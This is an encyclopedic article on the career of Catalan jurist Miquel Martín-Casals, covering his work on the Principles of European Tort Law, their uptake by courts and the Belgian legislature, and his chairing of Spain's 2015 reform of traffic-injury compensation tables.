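# Miquel Martín-Casals: career and work in European tort law

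## Education, university posts and fields of work

Miquel Martín-Casals is a Catalan jurist and emeritus professor of civil law at the University of Girona. He has spent most of his career on tort law, the rules that decide when a person must compensate another for harm outside a contract. He is important in European tort law mainly because he sat on the committee that wrote the Principles of European Tort Law, a model set of rules presented in 2005, and chaired the experts who prepared Spain's 2015 reform of the *baremo*, the statutory rules and tables that set compensation for death and injury in traffic accidents. Since 2019 he has also published on liability for harm caused by connected devices and artificial intelligence.

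### The basic terms

Suppose a delivery van hits a cyclist at a crossing and breaks her leg. If the driver was reading a message at the wheel, the cyclist can rely on fault liability, which requires showing that the defendant acted intentionally or without due care. If the driver did nothing wrong but the brakes failed because of a manufacturing defect, she can turn to the van's producer, who is under strict liability for defective products. She does not have to show that the producer was at fault, but she still has to prove the defect.

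Either way, she must also establish causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct or activity. If she had slipped on ice and broken her leg before the van arrived, the driver would owe her nothing for it, however badly he drove. Scope of liability is a separate question. Suppose she misses a job interview while in hospital, and her mother falls ill at the news. Neither would have happened without the collision, so causation holds for both. A court must still decide how much of this harm the driver is liable for, which is more a judgement about fairness and policy than a finding of fact.

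A comparative lawyer examines how the laws of several countries treat such a case. In England the cyclist has to show that the driver was careless, while in Germany the keeper of the vehicle is liable without fault. Comparative lawyers ask where the outcomes really differ, why, and, if someone is drafting common rules, which solution is worth copying. Much of Martín-Casals's work is of this kind. One example is *The Borderlines of Tort Law* (2019), an 846-page volume on the border between tort and contract that he edited for the European Group on Tort Law, the academic group that drafted the Principles. The Institute for European Tort Law's *Principles of European Tort Law* lists it among the Group's books.

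### From Barcelona to Girona

He graduated in law from the University of Barcelona in 1978 and took his doctorate there in 1984 with the extraordinary prize, a university distinction for outstanding theses. The source for the prize is his American Law Institute member profile, *Miquel Martin-Casals*, whose text he probably supplied himself. His published profiles mention the doctorate but not the thesis topic.

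The start of his teaching career has a better source, though it is also his own account. In a signed essay in the Jornades de Dret Català Tossa's *Quaranta anys d'evolució del dret català a les Jornades de Tossa* (2023), he recalls joining the Barcelona faculty in the spring of 1980, after military service, as an assistant in civil law under Encarna Roca. The next two dates come from *Miquel Martin-Casals*, an author's note at the Dutch bookseller Jongbloed that also reads like his own text. It lists him as associate professor at the Autonomous University of Barcelona in 1986 and professor of civil law at Girona since 1993. The Girona date is plausible, since one of his doctoral students completed a thesis there in 1996.

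He was also a visiting scholar at the Max Planck Institutes in Frankfurt and Hamburg and at the University of California, Berkeley. The American Law Institute profile gives no years for these stays. The Hamburg institute specialises in comparative and international private law, which fits his work in European tort law.

At Girona he directed the Institute of European and Comparative Private Law. The dates of his term are uncertain. A speaker's note for the Colombian Corte Suprema de Justicia's *XI Conversatorio Nacional de la Jurisdicción civil, familia, agraria y ambiental* describes him as the institute's director and head of its master's degree in tort law. It also mentions a decoration he received in December 2015, so he was apparently still director after that. By May 2026 the director was Jordi Ribot, his co-author on many papers.

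### Legislative drafting

Some of his early work was on legislative drafting. In the 1980s he belonged to GRETEL, a group of jurists who studied how legislators write statutes rather than what the statutes provide. In 1986 the group published *La forma de las leyes* ("The form of laws"), a 318-page collection of ten studies, with a Catalan edition at the same time. The group presented it as the first book on the subject in Spain. Reviewing it in the *Revista Chilena de Derecho*, Alejandro Vergara Blanco added that Spanish law did not then address the matter, while West Germany, Austria and Switzerland already had official drafting guidelines.

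The book goes through a statute from its title to its publication. The group argued that the title is part of the law, so a judge may use it to interpret the rest. Spanish statutes usually ended with a confusing mix of "additional", "transitional" and "final" provisions, and legislators were inconsistent about which label they gave the same content. The group proposed a single closing chapter instead, and offered criteria for sorting provisions to legislators who wanted to keep all the old labels. It warned that careless cross-references between statutes are risky. It also objected to laws that take effect on the day they are published, because publication has to include distributing the gazette so that people can learn what the law is. In the last chapter, the group turned all this into proposed guidelines.

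These seemingly minor points can affect how much money an injured person receives. When a parliament raises compensation for injuries, a transitional provision determines whether a cyclist hit the day before the increase gets the old amount or the new one.

Martín-Casals was one of the book's six authors, who also included Pablo Salvador Coderch and Carles Viver i Pi-Sunyer. It is hard to tell how much of it he wrote, because Vergara Blanco deliberately left out who wrote which chapter to stress the unity of the group. Martín-Casals remained interested in the subject, and the digital library Torrossa lists a 2005 chapter on drafting technique and legal language that he wrote with Salvador Coderch, María Teresa Castiñeira Palou and others. By then he had been drafting rules himself as a member of the committee for the Principles.

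### Catalan law and the Tossa conferences

GRETEL took most of its examples from Catalan statutes, and Catalonia was passing many at the time. Civil law varies within Spain because several regions keep their own rules on matters such as inheritance and property between spouses. The Catalan Parliament recovered the power to legislate in this field under the 1978 Constitution, and Catalan jurists had to decide how to use that power.

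Martín-Casals helped to found a regular conference on civil law in Catalonia. As a new graduate he had gone, at Roca's invitation, to a conference in Jaca on regional civil law. Some of the legal institutions discussed there seemed to him venerable relics, and one speaker attacked the draft Constitution for setting the age of majority as low as 18. In the spring of 1980 he remarked to colleagues in the faculty bar that Catalonia had no regular meeting of its own for proposing legislation. Ferran Badosa, another civil lawyer, asked with some irony why he did not organise one in his home town, Tossa de Mar. The first conference took place there a little over four months later, in September 1980, with Roca as director and Martín-Casals as secretary. About 60 jurists came to discuss *veïnatge civil*, the legal status that determines which of Spain's civil laws applies to a person. In 1982 the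 organisers decided to hold the conference in Tossa at the end of September in every even year.

The Girona institute organises the conferences, which are still running. *Divuitenes Jornades de Dret Català a Tossa* (2015), a report in the *Revista Catalana de Dret Privat*, confirms that the institute organised the 2014 edition. In 2025 the institute published the papers of the twenty-third conference.

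His essay sets the conferences beside the phases of Catalan law-making, and the order of events suggests that they may have influenced legislation. In September 1984 the third conference debated how freely people should be able to dispose of their property at death. The Catalan Parliament passed a law on intestate succession in 1987 and a whole succession code at the end of 1991. In 2014 the participants went through the preliminary draft of the Catalan Civil Code's sixth book, on obligations and contracts, while it could still be changed. But the essay began as a speech of thanks for a prize that the Catalan notaries' college had given the conferences, so some generosity is to be expected. The dates would also look much the same if the organisers had simply picked topics the legislature was already working on. It is safer to say only that the conferences gave professors, notaries, registrars,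 judges and practising lawyers a regular occasion to argue over Catalan bills.

The volume from the sixteenth conference contains Martín-Casals's principles for a proposed regulation of tort liability in the Catalan Civil Code. It also includes "El mal samarità" ("The bad Samaritan"), a chapter he wrote with Albert Ruda on taking away profits made by harming others. The subject is awkward for tort law, which normally bases what the defendant owes on the victim's loss, not the defendant's gain.

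He wrote on family law in the same years as he worked on the Principles. With Ribot he edited *The Role of Self-determination in the Modernisation of Family Law in Europe*, which the Universitat de Girona dates to 2003. His chapter compares how couples come under the Catalan and other Spanish statutes on unmarried opposite-sex couples. In an opt-in model, the partners have to take a step, such as registering. In an opt-out model, the rules apply because the partners live together, unless they agree otherwise. The choice matters most for couples who never think about the law, because an opt-in model leaves them without its protection and an opt-out model imposes duties they did not choose. He also published a comparative study of family mediation in 2001.

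### Doctoral students

The institute's list of doctoral theses (*Read theses*, Universitat de Girona) has twelve entries from 1996 to 2025. Martín-Casals supervised eleven of them, three jointly with Yves Picod of the University of Perpignan. Ruda, a former student of Martín-Casals, supervised the twelfth.

Most of the subjects are in tort law, and several concern problems that the van accident raises. Josep Solé Feliu (1996) wrote on the concept of defect in the manufacturer's liability. When a claimant doesn't have to show fault, almost everything depends on what counts as a defect. Mònica Casadellà Sánchez (2014) studied when a principal is liable for the people who work for him, which matters to the cyclist if the van driver has no money and his employer does. Maria Lubomira Kubica (2015) wrote on risk and strict liability in general.

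Ruda's thesis (2006) dealt with pure ecological damage, which is harm to the environment itself rather than to anyone's health or property. Such harm is difficult to fit into the basic model of tort law. If an oil spill kills seabirds that belong to nobody, it is unclear who should be able to sue and how a court should value the loss.

Later theses dealt with compensation systems, a subject he had also turned to in his own work. Luis Alejandro Holguín Galvis (2022) compared compensation for death in the main European legal systems to propose a model for Colombia, and Jaime Carlos Solis Mota (2023) examined how Spain's reasoned offer and reply, a procedure for settling claims, works in practice. The most recent thesis, by Álex Edmundo Zúñiga Tejos (2025), is on gross negligence.

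Several of these students stayed in the field, and Martín-Casals thus trained a good part of what is now a recognisable Girona group in tort law. The title page of *Dret civil. Part general i dret de la persona*, a textbook by Arroyo i Amayuelas, Bosch Capdevila and colleagues, lists Solé Feliu as full professor of civil law at Girona. In 2025, almost thirty years after his thesis, he published an article on how the EU's new Product Liability Directive defines a defect. Ruda has been dean at Girona since 2016 and co-chairs the Spanish hub of the European Law Institute with Kubica, according to the Institute's *Albert Ruda*.

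### Memberships and awards

He joined the European Group on Tort Law in 1998. He is an elected member of the American Law Institute, whose judges, practitioners and professors publish the Restatements, systematic summaries of American law. The International Academy of Comparative Law in The Hague elected him in 2011. He also belongs to GRERCA, a French-speaking research group on liability and insurance whose members, mostly French and Belgian, have taken part in reforming their countries' tort law. In 2020 he wrote a critique, in French, of the treatment of causation in the French and Belgian reform drafts.

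Most of his awards date from 2015, the year the Spanish parliament passed the *baremo* reform. The best documented is the Cross of Honour of the Order of San Raimundo de Peñafort, a Spanish decoration for jurists. The Ministerio de Justicia's *Condecoraciones de la Orden de San Raimundo de Peñafort* (2015), the official list for that December, lists him but gives no reasons for the awards.

The American Law Institute profile is the only source for two other prizes. The Pan-European Organisation of Personal Injury Lawyers (PEOPIL) named him European Lawyer of the Year for personal injury, and a Spanish association of specialised lawyers gave him its Magistrate Ruiz Vadillo Award. The profile says only that both recognised his work. Universitat de Girona's *Dr Miquel Martin Casals Jurist of the Year 2015* credits him with contributions to European tort law and with leading the experts who drafted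 the new traffic compensation law. It does not name the awarding body and may well refer to the PEOPIL prize under another title. The Inade Foundation honoured the whole expert committee for the same draft.

### Emeritus professor

The Tossa volume of 2023 still lists him as a full professor. By 29 May 2026 he was emeritus, according to apd.cat's *More medical malpractice lawsuits in Girona threaten to leave patients without insurance* (2026), a news report on a medical liability conference at the Girona law faculty.

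He warned there that claims against doctors and hospitals had risen fast and that, if the rise continued, insurers might decide the risk was no longer insurable and leave the market. Injured patients would then bear the consequences, because their right to compensation would be worth little if nobody could pay it. The report gives no figures for claims or premiums, so this is an experienced observer's judgement rather than a measured trend.

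Although he chaired the traffic reform, he was also sceptical of the remedy that has had most attention in Spain, a *baremo* for health care modelled on the one for traffic accidents, because he thought it would lower what injured patients receive. This objection leaves him with a difficulty, since lower awards would make the risk easier to insure. The proposal at the conference was a broader statute covering quality of care, risk management, out-of-court dispute resolution, the liability rules themselves and the role of insurance. If better care and risk management prevented enough injuries, insurers could pay out less without any patient getting a smaller award, but it is unclear whether a statute can achieve that.

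## The European Group on Tort Law and its Principles

In 1993 Jaap Spier, then a professor at Tilburg in the Netherlands, called together a working group to compare how different countries answer the basic questions of tort law. It began with the limits of liability, and the subtitle of its first book, *Keeping the Floodgates Shut*, gives an idea of the worry behind that choice. As Koch (2003), in *The Work of the European Group on Tort Law*, tells it, the members then took on the more demanding job of drafting principles for a future European tort law. (The Institute for European Tort Law dates the Group to 1992.)

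Christian von Bar, an early member, soon left for his own project, the Study Group on a European Civil Code, which drafted a competing set of tort rules. In *Introduction to this special issue*, Martín-Casals (2003) remarked that the Study Group wrote its rules from the victim's point of view.

By then Spier's group had more than twenty members, most of them from EU countries, and Martín-Casals was the only one from Spain. The American members knew from the Restatements how to write model rules. The Group also wanted a member from South Africa, whose law mixes English and continental traditions, and one from Israel, which had experience of turning English case law into a code. From 1999 the European Centre of Tort and Insurance Law (ECTIL) in Vienna gave the drafting a permanent base.

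### How the Group worked

The Group divided tort law into topics, such as damages, causation and fault. For each topic the members agreed on a questionnaire that combined theoretical questions with invented cases. The cases mattered because lawyers from two countries can both speak of "fault" and still decide the same accident differently. Members or guests answered the questionnaire for their own countries, the project leaders wrote a comparison of the answers, and the members debated the results at a plenary meeting. The Group drafted rules only after that debate.

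Koch, an Austrian member, gives the example of strict liability, which shows how much the text owes to compromise. The group received fifteen country reports. French courts imposed liability without fault very widely, while English courts hardly ever did, even for traffic accidents. Germany had separate statutes for particular dangers, which left out comparable ones such as motor boats and dams. Koch and Helmut Koziol, another Austrian, drafted a general clause modelled on a Swiss reform proposal, with defences that became harder to use as the danger increased.

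A majority accepted this draft, but the Group later revised it heavily. Koch suspected this was partly because different people had attended the two meetings. The narrower replacement covered only what English law already treated as strict liability and left each country free to go further. Koch admitted that this might not be ideal.

According to his American Law Institute profile, Martín-Casals sat from 2003 to 2005 on the drafting committee, which merged the drafts on separate topics into one text. A first complete draft already existed when he joined. The Group presented the finished Principles in Vienna in May 2005 and published them under all its members' names, so it is hard to tell which articles he influenced most.

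### From the basic norm to the standard of care

In *The 'Principles of European Tort Law' (PETL) at the beginning*, Martín-Casals (2017) describes the drafters' purpose as finding rules that European legal systems already shared, and proposing something better where they found none or thought the shared rule was poor. Readers therefore cannot treat every article as a summary of existing law.

Article 1:101, the basic norm, makes a person liable for damage that the law attributes to him. The three main grounds for attribution are that his fault caused the damage, that his abnormally dangerous activity caused it, or that someone working for him caused it in the course of that work. The careless van driver is liable because he was at fault, and his employer is liable for the damage too because the driver was working for him. A company that stores explosives might be liable for an abnormally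 dangerous activity, but ordinary driving does not count as one because the Principles exclude activities in common use.

Article 4:102 sets the standard of care as that of a reasonable person in the circumstances and lists what a judge should consider: the value of the interest at stake, the danger of the activity, the expertise expected of the person carrying it out, whether the damage was foreseeable, how close the parties' relationship was or how much one relied on the other, and what precautions were available and at what cost. For example, a driver passing a school should slow down because children's lives are at stake and braking takes almost no effort.

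The factors on the list have no fixed weights, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. The Group calls this a "flexible system", an idea that goes back to the Austrian jurist Walter Wilburg. Martín-Casals defends it as a way to give judges discretion without making the rules too vague. But judges in two countries could apply the same list and reach opposite results, which would defeat much of the purpose of a common text.

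### Causation and uncertain causes

Article 3:101 adopts the usual test of causation, whether the damage would have happened anyway, and article 3:201 deals separately with scope of liability. The judge again weighs several factors to decide scope, including foreseeability, the ordinary risks of life, the value of the interest and the purpose of the rule that the defendant broke. The injured cyclist's missed job interview probably falls within the scope of the driver's liability, but it is less clear whether her mother's illness on hearing the news does.

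The more unusual rules cover cases in which nobody can prove what happened. Suppose two hunters fire carelessly at the same moment and a single bullet injures a walker, but no test can show which hunter fired it. Article 3:103 makes each hunter liable in proportion to the likelihood that he caused the injury, so each pays half. Some legal systems instead let the walker claim the whole sum from either hunter. Under the Principles, if one hunter has no money, the walker goes without half of his compensation.

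Article 3:106 applies the same idea when one of the possible causes lies with the victim. Suppose a doctor diagnoses a disease too late and the patient suffers a loss of €200,000. Experts estimate a 60% likelihood that the illness would have caused the loss anyway. The patient bears 60% of the loss, or €120,000, and recovers €80,000 from the doctor.

A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would award this patient nothing, since the likelihood that the doctor caused the loss is only 40%. If the likelihood were 60%, the same court would award the full €200,000, while the patient would get only €120,000 under article 3:106. Proportional liability therefore gives patients with weak evidence more than the all-or-nothing rule does, but gives those with stronger evidence less. The award also depends heavily on an estimate that experts can rarely make with much precision, and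 here a difference of ten percentage points changes it by €20,000.

### The economic case against harmonisation

The Principles soon had critics who doubted that Europe needed common tort rules at all. In *The Principles of European Tort Law* (2006), Van den Bergh and Visscher examined the project using law and economics, which judges legal rules by their effect on behaviour and welfare. They approved of much of the content, including the fault standard and proportional liability. The hospital example shows why an economist might like the proportional rule. If the hospital's mistakes cause 40 out of every 100 such losses, paying each patient 40% of their loss makes it bear the cost of those 40. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, it would pay for none and have less reason to take care.

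Van den Bergh and Visscher objected mainly to harmonisation itself. They found no evidence that differences between tort laws significantly discourage cross-border trade, one of its supporters' arguments. They also did not accept that companies need a level playing field, since wages, infrastructure and productivity would remain as unequal as before under common tort rules. They thought countries had good reasons to differ. A poorer country may prefer cheaper products with less protection, and reasonable care on the road in Stockholm could be excessive in Naples. Different rules also allow countries to learn from each other's results.

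This argument is strong against a binding European code but much weaker against a model text, which a court can use on one point and ignore on the next. A judge who borrows an article to fill a gap in the national code is doing the kind of learning that Van den Bergh and Visscher wanted to protect. However, the Group hoped for more than this, since it offered the Principles as a framework for a truly harmonised European law.

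Van den Bergh and Visscher also argued that several articles work against preventing harm, one of the aims that the Principles set for damages. They criticized the narrow rule on strict liability for this reason. They also objected to limiting compensation to normal losses, because someone who does not have to pay for unusually large losses has too little reason to avoid them.

### The 2023 survey

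A 2009 report to the French Senate dismissed the Principles as a scholarly contribution that might influence thinking but had "nowhere received any application". This was wrong, because the Spanish Supreme Court had been citing them since 2007. Martín-Casals replied in 2010 with an article on the Spanish cases, and in 2023 he published a wider survey of legislation and case law.

Martín-Casals relied largely on the European Tort Law Yearbooks, in which a reporter for each country describes the year's developments. He warned that these reports could overstate or understate the Principles' influence. An enthusiastic reporter may see it where the court never thought of the Principles, and one who has grown tired of such references may stop recording them. He also accepted that a law can resemble the Principles without deriving from them. These are sensible cautions, and another is that he was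 assessing a text he had helped to write and wanted the Group to continue.

Most of the cases citing the Principles came from Spain. By the end of February 2023, the Civil Chamber of the Supreme Court had cited them in at least 20 judgments and the provincial courts of appeal in at least 320 decisions. The Spanish Civil Code has few provisions on tort, so judges have gaps to fill. They sometimes used the Principles almost as a textbook, for instance to explain the difference between causation and scope of liability. The Principles also influenced the 2015 traffic compensation law, and in 2019 the Supreme Court used them to support an award for replacement prostheses.

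Martín-Casals thought the most influential decision was probably one from 2007. A woman went to dinner at the home of close friends and, knowing the house well, walked straight towards the kitchen. The middle of the corridor was dark, and she stepped on a small toy with wheels, fell and was injured. She lost at first instance and won on appeal. The Supreme Court then found for the hosts, relying on the factor of proximity or special reliance in article 4:102. It reasoned that the hosts did not have to light every part of the corridor or clear away every toy, because the guest was so familiar with the house.

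This may well be a misreading. Closeness usually raises the standard of care, since people who rely on someone expect that person to look out for them, but the court used it to lower the standard. The Spanish reporters doubted that the court understood the factor in the sense intended in the Principles, and Martín-Casals repeated their doubt. The Supreme Court's Social Chamber was more plainly mistaken, as it mostly confused the Principles with the Principles of European Contract Law. The number of citations is therefore a poor measure of how well the judges understood what they cited.

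There were fewer references to the Principles outside Spain. In Portugal, a teacher sued a school board president who had deliberately left information out of the teacher's application for a higher grade. In 2009 the Supreme Court awarded the teacher damages for distress but not for the lost chance of promotion, because he had not proved that he would have been promoted. It cited the Principles' basic test of causation. Martín-Casals suggested that, with more research, the court could have used article 3:106 to compensate the lost chance too.

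Polish and Czech judges turned to the Principles on a different question, whether the relatives of someone who survives with very serious injuries can claim compensation for their own suffering. In 2005, the Principles went further than some countries by allowing such claims. The Polish Supreme Court awarded this compensation in three decisions in 2018, one of which mentioned the relevant article of the Principles. In 2019, the Czech Supreme Court cited the same article to explain how serious the injury must be.

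At the European Court of Human Rights, the Principles appeared only in separate opinions. In 2014 the Court awarded the shareholders of the Russian oil company Yukos about €1.87 billion. Two dissenting judges, citing article 3:101, argued that the company would have gone into liquidation even without the state's unlawful pressure.

The best-known case in the survey is *Urgenda*, in which a Dutch environmental foundation sued the state over its climate policy. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by 2020. The court held that the state must do its part even though its emissions are a small part of a global problem. For this it relied mainly on the European Convention on Human Rights, but it also referred to article 3:105 of the Principles, under which people who each contributed to some unknown part of the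 damage are presumed to have caused equal shares. The article fits the case only loosely, because it is a rule for dividing compensation and Urgenda wanted an order to reduce emissions. The Principles probably gave the court extra support for a conclusion it could have reached without them.

### The Belgian reform

The Principles' influence on legislation is easier to trace when the drafters explain their choices. The overlap between the Principles and Austria's 2005 reform draft is easy to understand, since Koziol had a leading role in both the Group and the working party that wrote the draft. Belgium provides better evidence of influence. When Martín-Casals wrote, a bill for a new book of the Civil Code on tort law had just reached parliament, and its commentary cited the Principles repeatedly, including as the direct source of a rule that denies compensation for lost profits from unlawful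 activities.

The bill also proposed proportional liability. Belgian courts had treated a lost chance of recovery as damage distinct from the illness or lost income. A public insurer that had paid benefits for the illness therefore could not recover them from the person liable, who legally owed compensation for the lost chance instead, and a victim could be paid for both. The drafters avoided this problem by treating the lost chance as a question of uncertain causation, as in article 3:106.

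Parliament kept both proportional rules when it passed the book in February 2024, and the book took effect on 1 January 2025. In the English translation, *Book 6*, article 6.22 gives the injured person partial compensation in proportion to the probability that the defendant's fault caused the damage. A Belgian court that accepted the 60% estimate in the earlier example would award the same €80,000. Article 6.23 covers the hunters, but a hunter who proves that his shot did not cause the injury pays nothing.

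The Principles were only one of the models for the Belgian reform. *The Reform of Belgian Tort Law* (De Rey, 2025) also lists the Dutch, German and Swiss codes and the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of model rules for European private law that includes the Study Group's work on tort. Strict liability was hard to agree on in Belgium too. The experts who prepared the reform had also wanted a special regime for hazardous activities, but it met too much resistance.

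The Belgian law is the best support for Martín-Casals's claim that the Principles have been more than an academic exercise. Askeland (2026), in *Court Practice and Harmonisation*, studied 25 years of cases from the same yearbooks to see whether supreme courts were reasoning in ways that harmonise the law. The study concluded that the Principles and the Draft Common Frame of Reference had had a relatively modest influence, far less than EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights. The two findings are compatible because Martín-Casals looked for places where the Principles had had an effect, and even hundreds of citations in one country can have little effect on the others.

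### A second version

In the same survey, Martín-Casals asked whether the Group was "simply a zombie" that had outlived the other groups working on European private law. He thought it was not, and argued that the influence of the Principles justified a revised version, which he called PETL 2.0. But the gaps in the Principles are a better reason to revise them than their past influence, which is a fairly weak one.

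The Group had been working on some of them for years. It planned a series of comparative books in preparation for a revised and expanded edition, and Martín-Casals edited the volume on tort and contract, *The Borderlines of Tort Law* (2019). One of the main problems arises when the same act is both a breach of contract and a tort. Suppose a warehouse carelessly ruins a customer's furniture, and the contract limits its liability to €1,000. If the customer can sue in tort and ignore the contract, the limit doesn't protect the warehouse. French law generally prevents this by confining the customer to the contract claim, whereas German and Dutch law let the customer choose.

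Belgium reversed its position on this question in its new code. The customer may now sue in tort, but the warehouse can still rely on the limit in the contract, except in cases of personal injury or intentional harm. De Rey cites *The Borderlines of Tort Law* for the comparative background, although the citation doesn't show that the legislators used the book.

Strict liability is the most urgent gap in the Principles. *The Principles of European Tort Law* (Chappuis, Forster and Kadner Graziano, 2024) is a special issue on what they lack, and the title of one article calls strict liability their "black hole and central building site". Road traffic is the obvious weakness, because most European countries make the keeper of a vehicle liable without fault, but the compromise with English law left ordinary driving outside the Principles' strict liability rule. The Group agreed that this part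 needed revision first, and in 2023 it began drafting new provisions, which it intended to send to outside experts for comment.

Progress since then has been slow, at least in public. The programme of ECTIL's *25th Annual Conference on European Tort Law* (2026), held in Vienna in April, listed a special session on harmonisation, but the Institute for European Tort Law still describes the revised edition as forthcoming. There is no sign of a finished text, so courts and legislators who consult the Principles are still using the 2005 version.

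## The Spanish compensation system for traffic injuries

Unlike the Principles, Spanish law has set compensation amounts for traffic injuries and deaths since 1995, in a schedule called the *baremo*. Martín-Casals's work on the 2015 version has probably affected more people than any of his other work.

The preamble to the 2015 Act, published in Catalan as BOE's *Llei 35/2015, de 22 de setembre* (2015), explains why a statute should fix the amounts of compensation. Driving is one of the most common risks in daily life, and uniform rules mean that people with the same injury receive the same money. They also let victims and insurers predict what a court would award, so most can settle out of court. But a judge may not compensate other kinds of harm or award other amounts. The one exception is for unusual harm that the rules do not provide for, and for death and permanent injury it can add at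 most 25% to the basic sum.

The *baremo* determines how much a victim receives, and a separate rule determines who is liable. A Spanish driver who injures someone is liable without fault, unless the victim alone was to blame or the cause was force majeure unconnected with driving or the vehicle. Failed brakes are no defence, so the cyclist hit by the van could claim from the driver's insurer. If she had broken the safety rules by riding without a helmet, and this had made her injuries worse, she could lose up to 75% of the compensation.

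### The faults of the 1995 tables

The old system had a table of basic sums for each type of case and another of "correction factors" that raised them. In *Por una puesta al día del sistema de valoración del daño corporal* (2012), Martín-Casals complained that the system lumped personal suffering together with financial loss. It calculated lost income as a percentage of the basic sum, and the percentage depended on the victim's income bracket. Some victims therefore received money for income they had not lost, while others lost far more than the percentage covered. The Supreme Court had already begun to let victims claim some of the difference.

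The rules on death sorted relatives into mutually exclusive groups, so what a person received depended on who else had survived. If a man left a second wife and a daughter from his first marriage, the daughter received much less than she would have if there had been no widow, as if the widow's money would also benefit her. In 2009 the Supreme Court remarked that such rules belonged more to inheritance law or fixed-sum insurance than to liability.

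The amounts were also low. According to the preamble, Spain still lagged behind the most advanced European countries after twenty years of the system.

### From expert committee to statute

In September 2010, at the suggestion of the government's insurance directorate, a small group of experts began to study a reform. The group included representatives of victims' associations and of UNESPA, the insurers' association. In July 2011 the economy and justice ministries made it an official committee chaired by Martín-Casals, which is why his profiles give both 2010 and 2011. The other six members were a road safety prosecutor, a judge, a liability lawyer, a director of the state insurance consortium, a victims' representative and an insurers' representative.

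The ministries had asked for a report, which the committee decided to write as a draft law, drafting the articles one by one and starting with those on death. A Spanish research project on the Principles partly funded Martín-Casals's time as chair, and the insurance directorate took part in that project as an observer. His work for the committee therefore overlapped with his work on the Principles in practice as well as in ideas.

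The mandate ran out in July 2013 before the committee had finished its work, and the directorate kept its members on as a working group. In December 2014 the lower house urged the government to present a bill. A Senate committee approved the text without changes on 7 September 2015, according to the Senado's *Proyecto de Ley de reforma del Sistema para la valoración* (2015). The Act took effect on 1 January 2016.

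Parliament made very few changes to the valuation rules, according to the Comisión de Seguimiento del Sistema de Valoración's *Informe razonado previsto por la Disposición Adicional Primera de la Ley 35/2015* (2020), an official evaluation of the Act. The committee's influence is therefore unusually easy to establish, but because its members had conflicting interests, it is hard to say how much of the draft was the chair's own. The procedural rules, however, came from parliament. The government had recently abolished the minor criminal offences that gave injured people a cheap and simple route to court, so parliament required victims to claim from the insurer first and gave the insurer three months to make a reasoned offer or explain why it would not.

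### How the tables produce a sum

The Act covers death, permanent injury and temporary injury, and divides each into the same three parts.

| | Basic personal harm | Special personal harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | A fixed sum for each secondary victim | Increases for circumstances such as losing an only child | Expenses and lost support |
| Permanent injury | Points for loss of function and for disfigurement | Mainly loss of quality of life | Care, prostheses, adapting a home, lost earnings |
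| Temporary injury | A sum based on the length of recovery | Temporary loss of quality of life | Medical and other expenses, lost earnings |

When a traffic victim dies, the widow or widower, parents and grandparents, children and grandchildren, siblings and "close persons" can each claim a separate sum. Grandparents and grandchildren can do so only if the parent who linked them to the victim is already dead. One person's claim does not reduce another's sum. Relatives can lose their claim if they had no real relationship with the victim. Someone who had taken over the role of an absent parent can claim as a parent.

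*Jornada Nuevo Baremo Autos* (2015), a presentation by the insurer Allianz, reproduces an example from the newspaper *ABC*. A 40-year-old man who earns €38,000 a year after tax dies, leaving a widow and three children under 12. All four receive a basic sum, and the children's depends on their age. No special increase applies in this case. If both parents had died in the accident, the children's basic sum for each parent would have risen by 70%.

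Compensation for financial loss starts with €400 for each of the four under the 2015 table, or €1,600 in all, for travel and similar costs. They do not need receipts for this, and the insurer pays for the funeral separately. The main item is the family's lost income. The Act assumes that the man spent at least 10% of his income on himself, so the family's shares cannot total more than 90%. The widow's 60% and each child's 30% add up to 150%, so they are all reduced in proportion. The widow's share becomes 36%, or €13,680 a year, and each child's 18%, or €6,840.

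An actuarial coefficient then turns these yearly losses into lump sums. It depends on how long each person would have relied on the victim, which is at least 15 years for the widow and until age 30 for the children. It also accounts for public pensions, the chance that the survivor dies early, and interest. *ABC* put the family's total at €671,480, compared with €335,519 under the old tables.

For permanent injuries, a doctor first scores each lasting effect on a medical scale that runs to 100. Under the 2015 formula, a second injury counts as a percentage of the function left after the first. If the cyclist has one injury worth 40 points and another worth 20, the second counts as 20% of the remaining 60, or 12 points, and her total is 52. Disfigurement has its own scale of up to 50 points. Another table converts the points into euros according to age, and a younger person receives more because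 she will live longer with the injury.

The points don't depend on what the injury prevents someone from doing, so a damaged hand scores the same for a violinist and an accountant. A violinist who can no longer work as one claims for that under loss of quality of life, which has four grades, each with a minimum and a maximum. Victims are also compensated for financial loss, which includes help at home, measured in hours, and prostheses for the rest of the victim's life, up to a ceiling. Insurers pay the public health service directly for future hospital care.

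Temporary injuries end when the victim recovers or her condition stabilises. If the cyclist's leg heals completely, she receives money for the months of recovery, her expenses and her lost earnings, but no points.

### Close persons and prostheses

The Act most visibly resembles the Principles in its category of close persons. The Principles allow compensation for the suffering of anyone with a close relationship to the person killed, inside or outside the family. The Spanish rule is narrower. A close person must have lived with the victim as family for at least the five years before the death, and must have been especially close through kinship or affection. A nephew who grew up in the victim's house would qualify, but a lifelong friend from next door would not. Martín-Casals called this restrictive definition prudent. It keeps the number of claimants predictable, which matters in a system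 meant for quick settlement, but it uses living together as a proxy for affection.

In 2019 the Supreme Court drew on both the Act and the Principles in a case that the Act did not govern. The claimant had been injured in 2011 and needed replacement prostheses for the rest of his life. The Act would have covered them, but it applies only to accidents from 2016 onwards. The 1995 tables did not cover them, and a 2007 change in the law had also excluded expenses that arise after an injury has stabilised. Martín-Casals blamed that change on pressure from insurers.

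The court held that, under the case law on personal injury in general, compensation covers all the injured person's necessary expenses because it should restore the right to health as far as possible. It added that the Principles, which can supplement Spanish law, include reasonable expenses such as medical care in the financial loss. It ordered the insurer to pay €459,000.

The Principles were probably not decisive here. The first argument could support the award without them, and the Tribunal Supremo had already ordered an insurer to pay for the future prostheses of someone who had lost a limb in its *Sentencia 218/2016, de 6 de abril de 2016*.

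### The follow-up commission

The Act required a monitoring commission with equal numbers of members representing victims and insurers. The Ministerio de Justicia's *Resolución conjunta* (2017) appointed two members for each side and Martín-Casals as the professor of civil law. He chaired the working group that evaluated the Act, and his institute in Girona and researchers from other universities helped to collect the evidence. They received 286 completed questionnaires and, in December 2018, questioned panels of insurers, victims' associations, lawyers, judges and prosecutors, doctors and actuaries.

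The evaluation used insurers' figures to compare payments for accidents in 2015, the last year of the old tables, with those for 2016.

| Type of case | Change in total payments, 2015 to 2016 |
|---|---|
| Death | +59% |
| Permanent injury, over 50 points | +60% |
| Permanent injury, 7 to 50 points | +25% |
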